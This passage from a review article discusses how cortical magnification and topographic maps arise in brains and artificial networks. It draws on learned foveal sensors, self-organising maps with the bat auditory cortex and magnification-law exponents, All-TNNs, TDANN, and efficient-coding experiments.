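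The windows gradually became small and closely spaced at the centre, and large and widely spaced towards the edge. Cheung and colleagues also trained a version that could zoom by enlarging or shrinking the whole sensor. These were the error rates:

| Sensor | Digits of one size | Digits of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed even grid, can move | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Learned layout, can move | 5.1% | 24.4% |
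| Learned layout, can move and zoom | 4.0% | 24.1% |

A network that could zoom learned a much more even layout and performed about as well as the one with a detailed centre. The fovea therefore seems to do a similar job to a zoom lens, which eyes don't have. Digits were equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, so their location can't explain the detailed centre, whereas in All-TNNs the detailed centre came from where objects usually appeared.

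Poggio, Mutch and Isik (2014), in *Computational role of eccentricity dependent cortical magnification*, reach a similar layout by theory alone. They start from the need to recognise an object at many distances:

1. Place the smallest units side by side over a short stretch at the centre of gaze, so that they can represent a small, distant object.
2. As the object comes closer, its image grows, and each part of it moves outwards in proportion.
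3. Representing the same detail at the larger size takes the same number of units, but each is larger and further from its neighbours.

Poggio and colleagues derive a layout with the same number of units at every size, so the smallest units cover only the centre of the visual field and larger ones reach further out. From data on monkeys and people, they estimate about 40 units across at each size, with the smallest units spanning just under half a degree and the largest about 6°. They warn that these figures could be wrong by a factor of two. They explain why a magnified centre would be useful, but they didn't train a network to see whether one would emerge.

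### Topographic models of vision and language

Researchers can make neighbouring units have similar activations instead of similar weights. Margalit et al. (2024) did this in TDANN, a network that predicts both the responses and the spatial organisation of several areas of the primate visual system. TDANN keeps the shared filters of a convolutional network but assigns its units to positions on a sheet. Lu and colleagues point out that similar activations don't guarantee similar features. A unit for waves and a unit for surfboards might be active together because waves and surfboards often appear in the same photographs.

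Lu and colleagues compared both kinds of model with people. They flashed objects at 25 positions on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and measured how accurately 30 people identified each type of object at each position. The pattern of human accuracy correlated at 0.31 with that of All-TNNs with α at 10, far below the estimated maximum of 0.87. The correlation was 0.10 for convolutional networks, 0.09 for TDANN trained with labels, and −0.08 for TDANN trained without them. But TDANN had different training images and a different design, so the comparison doesn't show that its way of producing maps is worse.

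A map can also be made after training. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* arranges the features of a trained deep network on a sheet so that similar ones are close together. The resulting layout can reproduce patterns seen in the cortex, but unlike the layout in All-TNNs, it has no effect on what the network learns.

In 2025, researchers also built topographic language models, whose units have positions on a sheet. Training encourages neighbouring units to behave alike while the model learns to predict text. Text doesn't arrive on a surface like the skin or retina, so any clusters have to reflect similarities the model finds in language, such as those of meaning or grammar. As with All-TNNs, clustering is partly built in, so its presence matters less than which words or features cluster together and whether the same ones do in people. These models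 also tend to give each layer its own sheet, while the cortex is one continuous surface.

### Self-organising maps

All-TNNs have a fixed number of units at each position. In a *self-organising map*, an older model devised by Teuvo Kohonen, units can move towards the inputs that occur most often. Each unit has a fixed place on a line or sheet and a preferred input, which starts out random. The map learns by repeating three steps:

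1. Present an input v, such as a sound of a particular frequency.
2. Find the unit whose preferred input is closest to v.
3. Move the preferred inputs of that unit and its neighbours on the sheet towards v.

In the last step, the preferred input w of each unit changes by

ε × h × (v − w)

where ε is the step size and h is 1 for the closest unit and smaller for units further away on the sheet. With an ε of 0.5, a sound at 61 kHz moves a closest unit at 60 kHz to 60.5 kHz. If a neighbour at 58 kHz has an h of 0.5, it moves to 58.75 kHz. Over many steps, neighbouring units come to prefer similar inputs, and more units come to prefer common inputs than rare ones.

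*Kohonen's Network for Modeling the Auditory Cortex of a Bat* describes how Martinetz, Ritter and Schulten used this model to simulate part of a bat's brain. The bat emits calls at 61 kHz and detects movement from small changes in the frequency of the echo. It can detect a change of 0.02%, which corresponds to a relative speed of 3 cm per second, and this allows it to notice the beating of an insect's wings. Almost half the length of one strip of its auditory cortex serves frequencies close to 61 kHz. The simulation trained 125 units on sounds from 20 to 100 kHz, with echoes near 61 kHz three times as common as background noise. After 5,000 steps, the echoes also occupied almost half of the model's cortex.

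### The magnification law

For units along a line, Ritter and Schulten (1986), in *On the stationary state of Kohonen's self-organizing sensory mapping*, worked out exactly how the layout depends on the inputs. Let P be how common an input is and M the density of units that prefer inputs close to it. The derivation has three steps:

1. When the map has settled, the average pull on each unit is zero. Common inputs on one side pull it more often, while more widely spaced inputs on the other side pull it further each time.
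2. These pulls cancel if P × (spacing between units)^(3/2) is the same everywhere.
3. The density of units is 1 divided by the spacing, so M is proportional to P^(2/3).

If inputs in one half of a range are eight times as common as those in the other half, they get 8^(2/3), or four times, as many units. Villmann and Claussen, in *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas*, list other possible exponents. A layer of 100 units would divide like this:

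| Exponent | When it applies | Units for the common half | Units for the rare half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Only the closest unit moves | 67 | 33 |
| 2/3 | Many neighbours move too | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | The map carries as much information as possible | 89 | 11 |

An exponent below 1 means that common inputs get more units than rare ones, but fewer than they would in proportion to their frequency. The standard self-organising map therefore doesn't produce the layout that carries the most information. The exponent of 2/3 holds only for one-dimensional inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to the surface of the skin or the visual field.

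For the simulated bat, the band from 59 to 63 kHz is 5% of the range but contains about 76% of the sounds. With an exponent of 2/3, the law gives this band about 41% of the units, which is close to the simulated result, while an exponent of 1 would give it 76%. The agreement with the real bat is less informative, because the researchers chose how common echoes were in the simulation, and a different choice would have produced a larger or smaller area.

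### Comparing the causes

Researchers can test how experience affects an artificial network by changing its training data. Rotating the training photographs changes which angles a classifier discriminates best, and shifting them moves the varied region of an All-TNN. Most of the evidence from animals is less direct. The star-nosed mole's cortical map matches how it uses its rays, but evolution and early growth could explain the match as well as use does.

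*Survival value.* A standard training loss averages error over all examples, so a rare mistake adds little to it even if the mistake would be disastrous. Natural selection depends on the consequences of mistakes, so a rare sound made by a predator could matter more than a common harmless one. Self-organising maps suggest how a brain might allow for this. Villmann and Claussen describe maps in which the size of each learning step depends on how common the input is, and it could similarly depend on how important the input is. A sound one eighth as common as another would get the same density of units if each occurrence caused a step eight times as large.

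This argument is about what brains could do, and testing it would require a measure of an input's importance that doesn't come from the size of its cortical area. Villmann and Claussen also mention the *perceptual magnet effect*, in which people distinguish rare stimuli precisely and common ones only roughly. So even people don't always discriminate more finely between stimuli they encounter more often.

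Brains use energy for activity and wiring, but most training losses don't penalise either. Lu and colleagues estimated how much energy their networks would use if they consisted of biological neurons, by adding up the size of the signals each unit receives and sends. By this measure, All-TNNs with α at 10 used 36% less energy than locally connected networks and about 94% less than convolutional ones. The All-TNNs also used more energy in the varied region than elsewhere. Training never penalised energy use, so the saving was a side effect of smoothness.

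The preprint suggests that cortical magnification evolved as a compromise between good vision and low energy use. The networks show that such a compromise is possible, but this doesn't establish that it is why brains have a magnified centre, partly because the energy estimate leaves out the length of the connections.

An image classifier usually receives an even grid of pixels, while a brain receives signals from uneven sense organs. *Modeling the Somatotopic Map* attributes the distortion of the touch map to the uneven density of touch receptors in the skin. The retina accounts for much of the magnification in V1. Lu and colleagues suggest that the layout of All-TNNs might become more even if they received images sampled as the retina samples them, because the sampling would already provide some of the magnification. They haven't yet tested this.

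The learned fovea is the clearest experimental evidence from an artificial system that the body affects the layout. When Cheung and colleagues changed what the sensor could do, the best layout changed too. They compare the sensor's movements to those of the eye. They also compare training to evolution, because the windows are fixed once training ends. The comparison with evolution is loose, because training calculates how a small change to each window would affect the error, whereas natural selection depends on how well whole animals survive and reproduce.

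Early advantages can last in both kinds of system. The mole's most important ray develops first, and features that a network learns first tend to keep a larger share of the variance. In All-TNNs, the maps formed early in training and then changed little while accuracy continued to improve. Lu and colleagues compare this with the visual cortex, where some basic structure also matures early. But a network usually starts from random weights, while a newborn brain already has wiring shaped by evolution. Lu and colleagues ask whether retinal waves, spontaneous activity in the retina, could create a map without any images. If they can, a brain could have a layout that looks learned before it has seen anything.

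### Does efficient coding explain both?

Efficient coding could account for the similarities between brains and networks if both have limited resources and similar inputs. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested how far the idea goes without any labels or task. Each of the 11 layers in their network works in two steps:

1. Apply nine fixed filters, eight of which detect edges at different angles.
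2. Find the principal components of the results across many photographs, and keep only those with the most variance.

People were asked to match groups of images that strongly activated the same feature in the last layer of a network trained on 10,000 photographs. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on a million labelled images. When only the last layer learned and the others stayed random, accuracy was 60%, so the result depended on learning in the earlier layers too.

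The network's features also predicted human brain activity better than those of an untrained network. Adding ordinary training with labels further improved the predictions in the later layers. With only 1,000 training images, this combination did better than labels alone, but with 10,000 the two were about equal. Passi and colleagues conclude that efficient coding is not enough on its own but complements learning from a task.

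These results support efficient coding as a partial explanation of which features a visual system learns. They don't test the system's layout, because the network's units aren't arranged on a sheet and the researchers fixed the number of components in each layer. The comparison with brain activity may also favour this method, because it selects features for their variance and high-variance features tend to dominate such comparisons.

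"Efficient coding" covers several rules that can predict different layouts. Suppose two independent features have variances of 9 and 1. One traditional approach equalizes the variances by tripling the second feature's signal relative to the first. The method used by Passi and colleagues would keep the first feature if there were room for only one. They argue that their rule suits later stages of vision, where the main difficulty is estimating complex features from limited samples. They may be right, but we can't use the general theory to predict a layout until we choose the stage and its limits.

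Whether efficient coding predicts an uneven layout also depends on where the inputs are measured. In the images that Cheung and colleagues used, the digit was equally likely to be anywhere, so its position in the image gives no reason for a detailed centre. But once the network had moved its sensor to the digit, the digit was usually at the centre of the sensor. Measured at the sensor, the inputs were uneven, so efficient coding would predict an uneven layout. With zoom, the network could fit the digit to the whole sensor, which would make the inputs more even. This would explain both results, although Cheung and colleagues didn't measure the inputs this way. Because the inputs partly depend on the system's own behaviour, we can't treat them as a cause separate from the body.

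Similar layouts can also have different causes. Image classifiers discriminate common angles more finely even when they have plenty of units, apparently because of the order in which they learn. Researchers could estimate the exponent of the bat's cortical map by recording how often each frequency reaches its ears. A value near 1 would fit the goal of maximising information, and one near 2/3 would fit a standard self-organising map. But *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* points out that even these data would not show which learning process produced the map.
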